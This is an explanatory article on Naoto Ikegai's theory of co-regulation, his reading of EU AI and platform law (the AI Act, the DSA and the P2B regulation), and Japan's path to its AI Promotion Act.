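# Naoto Ikegai on Japan's AI law and information governance

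## Ikegai's career and his theory of co-regulation

Naoto Ikegai (生貝直人) is a professor of information law at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo who compares Japanese and European Union law on data, online platforms and artificial intelligence. He sat on the Cabinet Office study group whose interim report of February 2025 led to Japan's AI Promotion Act, a law on AI research, development and use that carries no penalties. He now sits on the expert panel that advises the government on implementing it. A law without penalties works only if firms follow guidance the state cannot enforce, and Ikegai was writing about how states get firms to do this well before Japan had an AI law. His answer is co-regulation, in which private actors work out and apply the detailed rules while the state sets aims, monitors and backs the rules up. In self-regulation, firms or industry bodies make and apply their own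 rules without legal backing. Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that are not legally binding, while hard law means rules that are.

Ikegai received his doctorate in socio-information studies from the University of Tokyo in 2012, and his profile on researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, lists a prize for the best dissertation. He then spent two years as a researcher posted to the National Institute of Informatics, according to the biography in his 2023 talk on generative AI and the law, *生成系AIと法制度*. After jobs that included a University of Tokyo lectureship and a research post with the Japan Science and Technology Agency, he joined Hitotsubashi in 2021, where he teaches business law to graduate students who already have careers.

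His book *情報社会と共同規制* ("The information society and co-regulation") came out in 2011, a year before his doctorate. It compares practice in the United States, Europe and Japan through cases that were pressing at the time: harmful content on children's mobile phones, privacy in targeted advertising, copyright infringement on file-sharing and video sites, and copy protection for online music. His entry in NII's database of publicly funded research, *Ikegai Naoto 生貝 直人*, lists a paper on privacy co-regulation from 2013 and a talk on big data and co-regulation from 2014. By 2023 the listed titles had shifted to EU law on platforms and AI, which is also the subject of a research grant he leads until 2027.

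### Between state rules and self-regulation

Ikegai summarizes his theory in 消費者委員会's *消費者法分野におけるルール形成の在り方等検討ワーキング・グループ 第32回議事録* (2021), the minutes of a hearing on co-regulation. A working group of Japan's Consumer Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, held the hearing on 12 July 2021. Ikegai was given fifteen minutes to speak and then took questions. The minutes name every speaker, which makes clear which views are his. The first half of his slides, *自主・共同規制によるルール形成の在り方について* (2021), covers points he skipped in the talk.

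Ikegai argues that detailed state rules work badly online because technology and business models change faster than officials can write rules, and because firms hold the expertise officials would need. Safety and privacy are hard to define uniformly across services. A single country has limited power over a global business, and a government that regulates online services in detail also has to consider freedom of expression.

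Leaving the matter to industry also has problems. Businesses may never write any rules, or their rules may be inadequate, unfair and weakly enforced. Digital businesses find it hard to maintain a stable trade body that could administer the rules over the long term. Consumers and other affected people often have no part in the drafting, which makes the rules less legitimate.

Ikegai's way out starts with a scale of four steps, which he adapted from a 2008 paper by Ofcom, the British communications regulator:

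- No regulation: the market itself prevents or solves the problem.
- Self-regulation: a trade body or similar group solves it with voluntary rules, though the government may state general principles.
- Co-regulation: voluntary rules and government measures solve it together, and the government does something to reinforce the voluntary part.
- Government regulation: the government defines both the aim and the process, and a public body enforces them.

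He told the working group that the steps form a continuum, because governments influence private rule-making to different degrees and in different ways. Policy writers often group the two middle steps as "self- and co-regulation" or call both a soft law approach. He said co-regulation usually involves a clear legal measure that reinforces the private rules. He drew this from EU definitions of 2003, under which a legislature sets an objective and entrusts the parties active in the field with achieving it. Those definitions lapsed in 2016, and he added that even the EU has no strict shared definition.

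The legal test leaves some cases unclear. A ministry that presses a trade body to write a code, and makes clear that it is watching, has certainly reinforced self-regulation, but no statute backs the pressure. Ikegai does not try to settle whether this is self-regulation or co-regulation. He cares more that the state keeps tightening or loosening its control as the problem and the market change. He regards neither approach as always the best choice.

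In practice, the private rules are often based on public ones that are themselves not legally binding. One of his examples is American online privacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published broad principles. The Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, turned them into more specific rules that advertising companies were supposed to follow. The FTC Act, which is binding, bans unfair or deceptive practices, and this lets the agency act on some breaches. The Japanese example on the same slide is a government model guideline for the sharing economy, with an industry certification scheme based on it.

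### Why firms keep rules that do not bind them

Private soft law lasts, in Ikegai's view, only where the people who make and maintain it have an incentive to do so. If the incentive existed without any help from the state, there would be no policy problem to solve. The government's role is therefore to supply incentives, and he usually names four:

1. A law or a government asks for the rules, openly or by implication.
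2. Firms want to remove uncertainty about what the rules are, so that they can plan.
3. Firms want a good name with customers and society, or some official seal of approval.
4. Firms expect stricter regulation if they do nothing, which scholars call the "shadow of regulation".

A Commission member could not picture how a government would bring about the third incentive, reputation, and asked Ikegai about it. He pointed to certification marks, such as those for privacy, and to evaluations by a capable body where consumers cannot judge a service for themselves. Civil society and consumer groups that work on digital issues have long been strong in the United States and have recently become strong in Europe, and their pressure gives reputation its force. Ikegai conceded that these groups are not very strong in Japan. A voluntary code brought over from Europe would therefore have less public pressure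 behind it in Japan, and the other three incentives would have to make up for it.

Governments can intervene while the rules are being developed or once they are in effect. At the first stage, a government can ask for a code through legislation or administrative guidance (the informal requests Japanese ministries use to steer firms). It can also demand improvements to a draft, approve the result, bring in groups the industry left out, help found a trade body or a neutral third party, or publish principles for the drafters to work from.

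Ikegai puts more weight on what comes after drafting. He told the working group that the job is only about 20 to 30 per cent done when the drafters finish, and that most of the cost and effort lies in getting the rules to work. He offered no measurement for this, and it is best taken as a rule of thumb from someone who has watched many codes. Continuous monitoring comes first on his list for the second stage, because without it nobody can tell whether a code is meeting its aim or why it is failing. He then lists regular reports and outside audits, correction of unequal bargaining power, support for those who need it, and penalties for serious breaches where a statute allows them.

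He recommended that Japan learn from a "community of practice" that the European Commission set up in 2013 to compare codes in fields as varied as fruit juice, sports betting and the energy use of data centres. Under its principles, a scheme should have clear targets with indicators from the start, and a review at which the participants decide whether to end, improve or replace it.

### What platforms change

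All of this developed around domestic trade bodies backed by the state. In the second half of his slides, which the Japanese Cabinet Office published as a separate file (内閣府, 2021), Ikegai explains why large online platforms disrupt this arrangement.

Firms that have operated in Japan for a long time, and their associations, will often do what a ministry informally asks. Ikegai thinks foreign platform companies are much harder to influence this way because they have no such history with Japanese officials. He has therefore turned towards co-regulation based in statute, in which the law sets the outline and companies fill in the detail, with provisions that also apply to companies abroad.

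Trade bodies are also scarce. Ikegai remarked that it is hard to imagine an association of search engines, and that two companies more or less make up the mobile operating system market. Social networks differ so much that a standard rule may fit none of them well. When a member asked why the platforms do not organise, Ikegai guessed that their interests diverge and that even the large American companies have quite different businesses. Some rules therefore have to be tailored to individual companies.

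Governments also have difficulty seeing what the companies do, because they cannot accurately observe from outside a service that runs on algorithms and large stores of data. Ikegai noted that consumer authorities have relied heavily on complaints, and he wanted them to use their own technical staff to find out more actively what happens inside transactions. He reported that other countries were setting up specialist monitoring bodies, requiring outside audits and, in some cases, obliging companies to hand over internal data. His main example was the EU's Digital Services Act, then still a bill. He had some experience of a gentler method from an earlier Commission panel on online platforms, in which companies report regularly on their voluntary efforts and consumers and experts respond. The panel's report, 消費者委員会's *オンラインプラットフォームにおける取引の在り方に関する専門調査会報告書* (2019), lists him as a member, then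 at Toyo University.

Maruyama, who chaired the working group, asked whether the law would have to require audits. Ikegai answered that voluntary audits are enough if they secure transparency and objectivity, as he had seen some industry bodies do through outside committees, and that the state should legislate where they fall short. He added a personal opinion, which recurs in much of his later work, that overly formal rules can damage innovation and sometimes fail to protect users, and that this danger is greatest with rules that bind a firm's conduct. He would let the state go somewhat further with rules that secure transparency and accountability, because he thought soft law could not work reliably without them.

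There is a fairly strong argument for treating rules on conduct differently from rules on disclosure. To write a conduct rule, legislators must know the right answer in advance, and Ikegai thinks they lack that knowledge about online matters. They need to know less to write a disclosure rule, and the disclosures give them the knowledge they would need for a conduct rule later. But a duty to open internal data to outsiders is a significant burden on a company, and Ikegai did not say in his answer at the hearing where that burden becomes too great.

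Maruyama also applied the theory to a new Japanese statute, which protects consumers who buy through digital platforms and sets up a council of officials and businesses. As she read it, the statute contains no general duty to self-regulate and no general power for the state to intervene, and she asked whether the council's rules would work. Ikegai, who said he had not studied the law closely, thought it left enforcement largely to self-regulation. He advised the government to monitor carefully whether it needed stronger powers and, in the meantime, to use incentives other than legal command, above all reputation. This advice is consistent with his theory, but a few minutes later he described reputation as a weak incentive in Japan.

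### A worked example: the EU's platform-to-business regulation

Ikegai used the EU's 2019 regulation on fairness and transparency for businesses that use online platforms as a case in which the legislators had laid out the steps themselves. The regulation protects small firms that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. Before proposing it, the European Commission compared five options in an impact assessment, and Ikegai explained the method to the working group.

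| Option | What it would have involved | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No action | No regulation |
| 1 | A request to industry to provide transparency and redress, with an observatory to watch the platform economy | Self-regulation |
| 2 | Loosely drawn legal duties on transparency and redress, with monitoring by the Commission and the observatory; four variants | Co-regulation |
| 3 | Detailed legal requirements, penalties from national authorities, a right for business users to reach data that the platform holds, and bans on certain contract terms | Government regulation |
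| 4 | Extension of existing EU directives on unfair practices and misleading advertising to dealings between platforms and businesses | Existing hard law, widened |

The Commission chose option 2. Platforms must write clear terms, give notice before changing them, disclose the main factors that decide rankings, and state who can access which data. They must also have a system for handling disputes, and trade associations can sue on behalf of the businesses they represent. Search engines must also explain their rankings. The law specifies what platforms must disclose but gives them considerable freedom in how they disclose it.

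The comparison illustrates Ikegai's distinction between conduct and transparency. Option 3 would have prescribed the contents of disclosures in detail and also restricted platforms' conduct, for example by banning clauses that stop a seller from offering better terms elsewhere. Option 2 was mostly limited to disclosure and redress. The categories in the table also overlap, since even the "pure" self-regulation of option 1 included a public observatory. Option 4 doesn't fit on the scale, because the scale ranks how strongly the state intervenes, regardless of whether it uses a new law or an old one.

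Ikegai noted on his slide at the hearing that the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission had proposed in December 2020, would shift some of the 2019 regulation's provisions towards direct regulation. He treats such shifts as normal, but in his account they should follow monitoring that shows a co-regulatory scheme has reached its limits. The 2019 regulation had applied only since July 2020, and five months is very little time for monitoring to show that.

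In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Göhsl (2026) reports in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Commission considered large parts of the regulation redundant because of the Digital Services Act. Göhsl adds that the regulation has a reputation for little practical relevance beside the newer laws, but that one obstacle to repeal is the Digital Markets Act's use of its definitions of online intermediation services and search engines.

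Member states have been more cautious. In June 2026 the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, proposed a compromise that would keep the "relevant provisions" and review them every three years (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the Council announced an agreed position on the whole package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow, so the repeal was still only a proposal in late October.

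This could be a move along Ikegai's scale, in which the EU tried a light form of co-regulation, found that it needed more, and is now removing what the stronger laws have replaced. It could also be a sign that loose transparency duties achieved little. Ikegai's theory does not settle which reading is right, because he expects the state to move in either direction and does not specify how much failure should trigger a move. Only the monitoring could provide the evidence to settle it, and his case for co-regulation depends on governments doing that monitoring.

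### Harada's objection

At the hearing, Ikegai said his 2011 book owed a great deal to a study of self-regulation in public law by Hiroki Harada, a law professor at Kyoto University who was attending as an observer. Harada agreed that rules without trade bodies were a major change, but said self-regulation used to mean that a fair number of firms formed an organisation or a certification scheme and made one another follow the rules. He asked what the terms "self-regulation" and "co-regulation" add when a rule covers one or two companies, since such a rule looks much the same as ordinary regulation that gives the regulated firm more freedom over the content.

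Ikegai admitted that he had no clear answer yet, but he offered two thoughts. The first was that soft law tends to fail among many small parties because they cannot hold one another to an agreement, which in game-theory terms is not self-enforcing. Because there are few platforms, something close to a gentlemen's agreement may work better among them than in an ordinary industry, within a framework that the government sets and monitors. The second was that platforms still share some principles. Under the EU's code against disinformation, each company made its own commitments under common headings, and Ikegai wondered whether such frameworks were a new kind of industry body that deserved more theoretical study.

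The first reply explains why the method might succeed, which was not quite what Harada had asked. It also has to be reconciled with Ikegai's warning that foreign platforms do not respond to informal requests. He did this later in the hearing, when he said that small numbers help provided that the law first supplies a firm basis. Under that condition, however, "self-regulation" means only that a company chooses how to meet a statutory duty, and Harada's description of it as flexible regulation seems about right. "Co-regulation" is a more accurate term, because the company still writes the detailed measures and the state still checks and reinforces them, which is all that Ikegai's definition requires. Competitors no longer keep one another in check, so auditors and public monitors have to make up for that.

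Harada also asked how soft law that spells out administrative duties differs from soft law that spells out private rights, such as codes on copyright. Ikegai thought that co-regulation works more easily with the administrative kind, because an agency can use its powers on its own initiative and when it chooses. But he said that soft law on private rights seemed to work rather well in practice, and that he wanted to understand why.

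## His reading of EU law on AI and online platforms

On 26 March 2024 Ikegai spoke to the Consumer Commission for about half an hour on how EU law on AI affects consumers. 消費者委員会 (2024) published minutes that name every speaker, and the slides by 生貝 give article numbers and quotations that he skipped in the talk. Officials had just presented a draft of a non-binding guideline for AI businesses. Ikegai, who had a small part in drafting it as a committee member, presented EU law for comparison. He used the version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament had adopted on 13 March, which was not yet final.

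### Before and after generative AI

Ikegai told the Commission that the subject of AI law changed when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. From about 2016, lawmakers had dealt with AI that processes information. They worried mainly about product safety, because a machine containing AI might injure someone, and about profiling, because a system that sorts people by their personal data may treat them unfairly. Outside the EU, governments relied on soft law.

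Generative AI produces information that circulates and influences people, so in Ikegai's view it brought AI into contact with everything information law covers. Disinformation and the health of the whole information environment became the central risks, copyright became a subject of dispute, and governments outside the EU also began to consider binding law. One of his examples was Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or lover, which Italy's data protection authority had temporarily stopped. He thought immersive conversations of this kind could also influence what people buy.

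He insisted that the older risks still matter and that regulators should distinguish between the types of risk. When a member asked whether AI risk resembles ordinary product risk, he said it depends on the case. He described an opaque component in a machine that might explode as an extension of a familiar safety problem, but placed profiling in recruitment with data protection.

This is a helpful way to sort risks, but the timeline is less clear-cut than he made it sound. According to his own slides, the EU's code of practice on disinformation began covering deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) in its June 2022 revision, some months before ChatGPT was released. European regulators were therefore already dealing with generated content when ChatGPT gave many more people access to the tools and made the problem a leading topic of debate.

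### The AI Act's duties

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with information-processing AI in mind. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice. Ikegai picked out manipulative techniques that seriously distort a person's judgement and cause significant harm, and systems that exploit someone's age, disability or economic situation.
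- High risk: strict duties apply. This level covers AI in products that already needed a safety assessment, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that includes school admissions, recruitment, public benefits, policing and the courts.
- Limited risk: firms must be open about the use of AI.
- Low or no risk: firms may follow voluntary codes.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep logs and technical documents, and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, it must also complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark. Some organisations that use such systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Ikegai reads these duties as adding to the EU's data protection law, which could not by itself require a full system of risk management. He also reminded the Commission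 that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes consumer protection, so a rights assessment should cover harm to consumers.

Generative AI did not fit the four levels, and in 2023 the negotiators added separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Providers of such models must normally document the models' design and training and inform the firms that build on them. They also have copyright duties. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, have heavier duties. They must test their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

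The line between the two groups is 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training. Ikegai mentioned that the figure could change. According to 欧州連合日本政府代表部's *EU AI規則の概要* (2024), a summary of the final Act by Japan's mission to the EU, a model above the line is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can argue that its model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. Both routes are needed because training compute only roughly tracks the harm a model could do. The line also matters to open-source developers, because the final Act exempts them from the duties to document a model and inform other firms only if the model is free, its parameters are public, and it does not have systemic risk.

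### Standards and codes as co-regulation

Most of these duties are general, such as a duty to manage risk, and don't specify what an engineer has to do. Ikegai said that a statute cannot spell out every requirement for products this complex. The EU supplies the detail through harmonised standards, so that, as Ikegai puts it, EU law decides the "what" and the standards bodies decide the "how". Once the legislators have set a requirement, the Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a technical standard that explains how to meet it. The Commission then announces the standard in the EU's official journal, and a firm that follows it counts as complying with the law.

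He calls this co-regulation, which fits because the state commissions the private rules and gives them legal effect. The arrangement also provides one of the incentives in his theory, the wish to remove uncertainty. *Standardised bias?* likewise argues that a presumption of compliance gives providers legal certainty and should help the EU win over firms in the global AI value chain.

Ikegai devoted a slide to the main objection, quoted in translation. According to the quotation, handing regulation to private standard-setters is a problem because people often regard standardisation as utilitarian, technocratic and undemocratic, and because groups that do take part have no guarantee that their contribution will count. The slide credits Christopher Marsden and Francesco Vigna. The words are probably from Marsden and Cantero Gamito's *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation?*, whose abstract warns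 of conflicts of interest, weak accountability and a lack of competence to judge human rights questions. The slide's other quotation classes harmonised standards as an instrument of co-regulation. It fits Vigna better, because Vigna (2023), in *Big Data and AI Applications for Health and Research*, proposes co-regulation as a solution to problems in data protection law. The match is likely, but it rests only on subject matter.

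Later critics have sharpened the objection. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the standards bodies for AI were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. This seems harder to fix than the industry skew, which more seats for consumer groups would help correct. Engineers can agree on the load a lift cable must bear, but they have no comparable test for when a recruitment tool treats applicants unjustly.

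Ikegai accepted that consumers and civil society have little room in standardisation. A member then asked him whether involving many stakeholders is the same as democracy, and whether risks like these need a law passed by the legislature. He answered that stakeholder participation is a way of achieving what democracy aims at. He thought it better for a legislature to agree on the framework and on a process open to all sides, and for the detailed rules to follow from that process. Where no law exists yet, guidelines have to take its place, and they need broad participation even more.

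By that test, the AI Act's standards are only half legitimate, because legislators approved the framework but the standard-setting process is not very open. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw propose that the European Commission preside over the drafting of "common specifications" for politically contested digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Act already lets the Commission write these when standards are missing. Using them routinely would answer much of the democratic complaint and would also move the Act considerably closer to plain government regulation on Ikegai's scale.

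Ikegai explained that providers of general-purpose AI models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act through a code of practice, drawn up under the Commission's lead, until standards exist, because standards take time and involve too few stakeholders. He described the code as the work of many kinds of stakeholder. The final Act gives them unequal roles, according to a summary by the Mission of Japan to the European Union. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, academics and other firms may support the process. The Office also monitors whether the code meets its aims and seeks regular reports from participants, with performance indicators. Ikegai had long said that codes need this kind of follow-up.

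### What changed after his talk

The Act became final in May 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024 with the structure Ikegai had described. Most of its provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The code of practice was due nine months after entry into force, but the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late.

In November 2025 a speaker at the Consumer Commission other than Ikegai said that the AI Act's high-risk rules and their standards were reportedly behind schedule, according to minutes from 内閣府 (2025). The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed that month, also covers the AI Act. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) describes the package as a recalibration of the rules where data protection and AI meet. The package's AI part proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other support were ready, with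 final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. At the end of March 2026, *AI規制・法令対応情報の収集・分析*, an overview by the Japanese AI quality group AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ (2026), still listed the simplification as under discussion and noted a backlash against the Act inside and outside Europe.

Ikegai's March 2024 remarks predate all this, so they show his view of the design but not of the delay. His warning that standards take time has held up well. The delay also exposes a weakness that he did not discuss with the Commission. When a law leaves private bodies to work out how to comply, slow drafting can delay the duties themselves. Legislators then have to choose between postponing their own law and enforcing duties that nobody has yet spelled out.

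### The Digital Services Act

Much of what AI generates reaches people through platforms, and platforms use AI to rank, recommend and remove content. Ikegai therefore gave a large part of his talk to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which had applied in full since February 2024. The law it updated, from 2000, broadly required platforms to act only once a problem came to light. Ikegai describes this as a change from a "liability regime" to a "responsibility regime", in which platforms must look for problems themselves because of their role in society.

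He divided the law into three parts, one of which concerns content moderation. Platforms must set out their moderation policy in their terms of use, including where algorithms make the decisions, and publish figures on removals and on the error rates of automated tools. A user whose post is removed is entitled to a specific explanation and can complain to the platform, then to an outside dispute body. The Commission collects the explanations in a database, which Ikegai said shows that automated systems make most of the decisions.

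Another part limits profiling. Platforms must disclose the main factors behind targeted advertisements and recommendations, and the largest must offer recommendations not based on profiling. Platforms may not target advertisements by profiling minors, or by profiling anyone using sensitive data such as health or religion.

The third part, which Ikegai called very interesting, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU; the Commission had named 17 such platforms and two search engines in April 2023. These companies go through a cycle:

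1. They identify the systemic risks of their own service, including effects on elections, public debate, fundamental rights and consumers.
2. They take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks, for example by adjusting a ranking algorithm. Codes of conduct, such as the one on disinformation, suggest how.
3. An independent auditor checks them at least once a year, both on these duties and on the codes they have joined.
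4. Approved outside researchers get access to internal data to see whether the measures work.

Ikegai said that Western governments cannot and should not ban disinformation as such. The cycle lets the law regulate how a service spreads material while leaving the choice of means largely to the company. He thinks the greatest problem in current rules on AI and platforms is that outsiders cannot see what companies do, and he admitted that even researchers like him often do not know what safety measures exist. Few consumers will read an audit report, but journalists and academics can, and he expects them to explain it to everyone else.

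### One fake video under both laws

Suppose a gang uses a commercial video generator to make a clip in which a well-known executive recommends an investment, then posts it on a very large social network.

The AI Act applies first. The developer of the underlying model must normally have documented it and, if the model is above the compute threshold, must also have looked for systemic risks such as large-scale deception. The company that offers the generator must add a machine-readable mark to the clip so that software can detect its origin. The gang, as the user of the system, must disclose that the clip is artificial, but it will not. The mark is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the gang's honesty, although the gang might remove it or find a generator that doesn't add one. A teenager who makes a similar clip as a private joke has no duty to disclose, because the Act excludes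 personal, non-professional use.

Once the clip is online, the DSA applies. A viewer or the executive can report it, and if the platform removes it, the platform must give the uploader reasons and a right to complain. The platform should already have assessed how its recommendations and advertising system might spread such fakes, and an auditor should have checked that assessment. Neither law guarantees that the platform will catch this clip before somebody sends money.

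Ikegai's own example was a live video call in which an AI-made double of a colleague or friend asks for a money transfer. The DSA's platform duties would offer little protection, because they apply to services that distribute users' material to the public. Protection in such cases has to come mostly from the AI Act's marking rule and ordinary fraud law.

Kuroki, a lawyer on the Commission who sues dishonest traders, asked whether soft law or co-regulation could restrain people who ignore rules altogether. Ikegai agreed that clearly unacceptable practices need hard law. He also distinguished general laws such as the AI Act from laws on a single problem, citing EU measures on political advertising and on violence against women, the latter covering deepfakes. Japan's AI guideline is general, and he said that Japan must consider specific problems separately. His case for co-regulation therefore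 covers companies with a reputation and a licence to lose, but not people who ignore rules altogether.

### Japan's platform law

Ikegai has taken part in the Japanese debate on these questions through two study groups of the communications ministry (総務省). The ministry's minutes of 7 November 2023 list him as present at the first meeting of a group on the soundness of information in digital space, whose remit included generative AI. He also attended its December session on international trends and a joint meeting with its working group in January 2024. A successor group began in October 2024. The ministry lists him as one of its nine members, and the minutes record him as present at its first meeting. The views set out here come from the minutes of the Consumer Commission, which attribute them to him. His attendance at the study groups does not mean that he agrees with their reports.

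The successor group's tasks include the operation of the Information Distribution Platform Act, a 2024 revision of Japan's law on internet providers' liability. The Act grew out of complaints about defamation. In its comments, 新経済連盟 (2023), a business association for the digital economy, quotes a draft in which a ministry working group found that about two-thirds of victims' requests for advice concerned the deletion of posts, and that platforms' request forms were hard to find. According to the successor group's terms of reference, the Act makes large platforms handle removals faster and be open about how they do so. By August 2025 the ministry had designated nine companies (新経済連盟, 2025).

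These two duties correspond roughly to the first part of the DSA, but they do not include the EU's cycle of risk assessment, audit and access for researchers. Under the Japanese Act, the executive in the fake investment clip can ask for its removal and should get a quicker answer. The Act does not oblige the platform to examine why its system recommended the clip to people likely to believe it.

Japan has approached that question with softer measures. In 2025 a working group of the ministry's study group drafted a guideline for monitoring how large social networks handle advertisements that impersonate real people. The ministry would use the results to press for improvement and to revise the guideline. This is close to the reporting arrangements that Ikegai has recommended since 2021. Such monitoring can run into difficulties without a statute behind it. In its response, for example, 新経済連盟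 asked whether the guideline covered all nine designated companies or only the five social network operators the ministry had interviewed, and wanted a proper study of the advertising market first.

The Commission's chair asked whether the EU had turned to hard law because guidelines could not secure a minimum of safety. Ikegai said that one motive was to protect fundamental rights. The EU also wanted to stop its 27 member countries from passing conflicting laws, and hoped to set rules that the rest of the world would follow. Japan cannot simply copy this reasoning, because the last two motives carry little weight for a single country with one legislature.

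### Free speech and the state

Japanese industry also has objections besides cost. 新経済連盟 (2022) opposed any duty to remove posts, warned of a chilling effect on expression, and doubted that a concept as vague as disinformation belongs in a law. 新経済連盟 (2024) complained that the ministry's group on the "soundness" of information had never made clear what soundness meant.

The constitutional argument behind this is the marketplace of ideas. Kento Yamamoto (2026), in *情報空間への国家介入の見取り図*, summarizes it in three claims: free expression serves the search for truth, among other values; competition between speakers, not the government, should decide which ideas prevail; and the remedy for harmful speech is more speech. Yamamoto replies that this argument treats freedom from the state as a means to an end, so the freedom deserves protection only to the extent that it achieves that end. It may have done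 so when professional publishers supplied most of the news and readers had time to weigh it, but platforms now choose what each person sees and have a commercial reason to choose whatever holds attention.

The constitutional scholar Masahiro Sogabe, who sat on both ministry groups with Ikegai, offers a further reply. As Yamamoto presents the argument, freedom of expression includes a right to know, and the state has a duty to act when people lack the information they need in a democracy. Sogabe finds support in a 2017 Supreme Court judgment on the fees of NHK, the public broadcaster. He confines the duty to improving the information environment and leaves the limits on regulating content as they are. But somebody has to decide which information people need, and if the state decides, it comes close to judging content.

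Ikegai gave the Commission a more modest answer. He said nobody can require all information to be correct, and that direct legal intervention in content is very difficult and often undesirable. He would first make AI-generated material recognisable as such, then have auditors, researchers and fact-checkers monitor what platforms do. This keeps officials away from individual posts, but it does not fully answer the industry's complaint about vague concepts. A regulator who can call a platform's efforts against "systemic risk" inadequate still has some influence over lawful speech, and the platform's safest response may be to remove more of it.

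## The 2024 study group and the AI Promotion Act

In February 2024, a month before he described EU law to the Consumer Commission, Ikegai co-authored an outline for a Japanese AI law with four practising lawyers. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024) came from a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team. It proposed a scheme, described as co-regulation, that covered only "frontier" models, the most capable ones.

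Under the outline, the government would designate certain developers by the scale and purpose of their models and give them seven duties, taken largely from voluntary commitments by American AI companies. Developers would have to test models in high-risk areas, share information about risks with the government, protect unreleased model weights and publish what their models can and cannot do. Companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards and codes. Each developer would report regularly to the state or a third party such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new government-backed body. Officials would publish their assessment and could demand corrections, inspect premises after a breach or an incident, and impose surcharges or criminal penalties. The outline does not specify the size of these penalties.

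The authors worried that a company from a country outside the international AI agreements might offer a powerful model in Japan while the government knew nothing about its data or security. They also worried that an American model might go wrong and its developer would answer regulators in Washington and Brussels first, because only those regulators had legal powers.

This is a joint text, so it does not show which provisions Ikegai favoured most. But a scheme with inspections and penalties is hard to reconcile with describing him as a supporter of light-touch regulation.

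### From the first meeting to the interim report

The government set up its study group in July 2024 under an existing AI Strategy Council. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. The group's 14 members included lawyers, academics, industry representatives and a consumer adviser. It first met on 2 August 2024, jointly with the council, and 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) gives the four principles that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida set for its work:

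- Japan should deal with risks and promote innovation together, with guidelines as the base and measures in proportion to the risk.
- The system should be flexible enough to keep up with technology and business.
- It should work alongside other countries' systems and follow international guidelines.
- The government should buy and use AI properly itself.

The group then heard from about 15 experts and organisations. Most of the Japanese companies wanted to rely on guidelines and existing law. At a hearing on 10 September, recorded in 内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the AI company ABEJA argued that risk depends on how people use a model, and that disclosing safety tests means little while testers have no common method. Preferred Networks, another AI developer, said that heavy reporting duties would cost start-ups too much. It also doubted that foreign companies would give Japan security information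 even if a law required it. If that is right, the February outline would have been hard to apply to the foreign companies it was meant to reach.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and NTT gave their views two days later, according to 内閣府's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). Google wanted to keep existing law and fill specific gaps, and NTT wanted guidelines first and binding rules only after actual cases of harm. Microsoft's Japanese arm went further and proposed that developers of very high-risk models be required to notify the government. It also proposed licensing the computing infrastructure behind such models, so that the infrastructure's operators could check that developers had given notice.

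Members disagreed as well. In August, one said that rules stricter than America's would remove the reason to develop AI in Japan. Another wanted as little regulation as possible, except for AI weapons. A third thought binding law should be restrained for now, but wanted developers of general-purpose AI to examine their risks and be open about them. That member had explained Japan's guideline for AI businesses to companies abroad, and they changed the subject once they heard it carried no penalties. This is only an anecdote, but it supports Ikegai's view that foreign platforms do not respond to informal requests.

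The group presented a draft report on 26 December 2024, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told his ministers to prepare a bill, as 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) records. A four-week public consultation drew 4,557 comments. According to the secretariat's breakdown, 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 of them and 38 organisations sent the other 340. Individuals wrote mostly about disinformation and regulation, while organisations feared that government surveys and certification would go too far. Officials added some laws and examples to the text but told members that its substance had not changed. Members approved it without objection on 4 February 2025, and 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) lists Ikegai as present. He therefore accepted the compromise, but we can't tell from this whether he would have chosen it.

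In the interim report, the group recommended binding rules only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. It reasoned that Japanese companies take compliance very seriously and might respond to a new regulation by holding back research and services more than necessary. The group also argued that a statutory duty without a penalty can still discipline companies at home and abroad. It gave no example, and the claim is doubtful for companies abroad. A company that holds back for fear of breaking a Japanese law will probably honour an unenforceable duty too, but the companies in the anecdote had shown no such caution.

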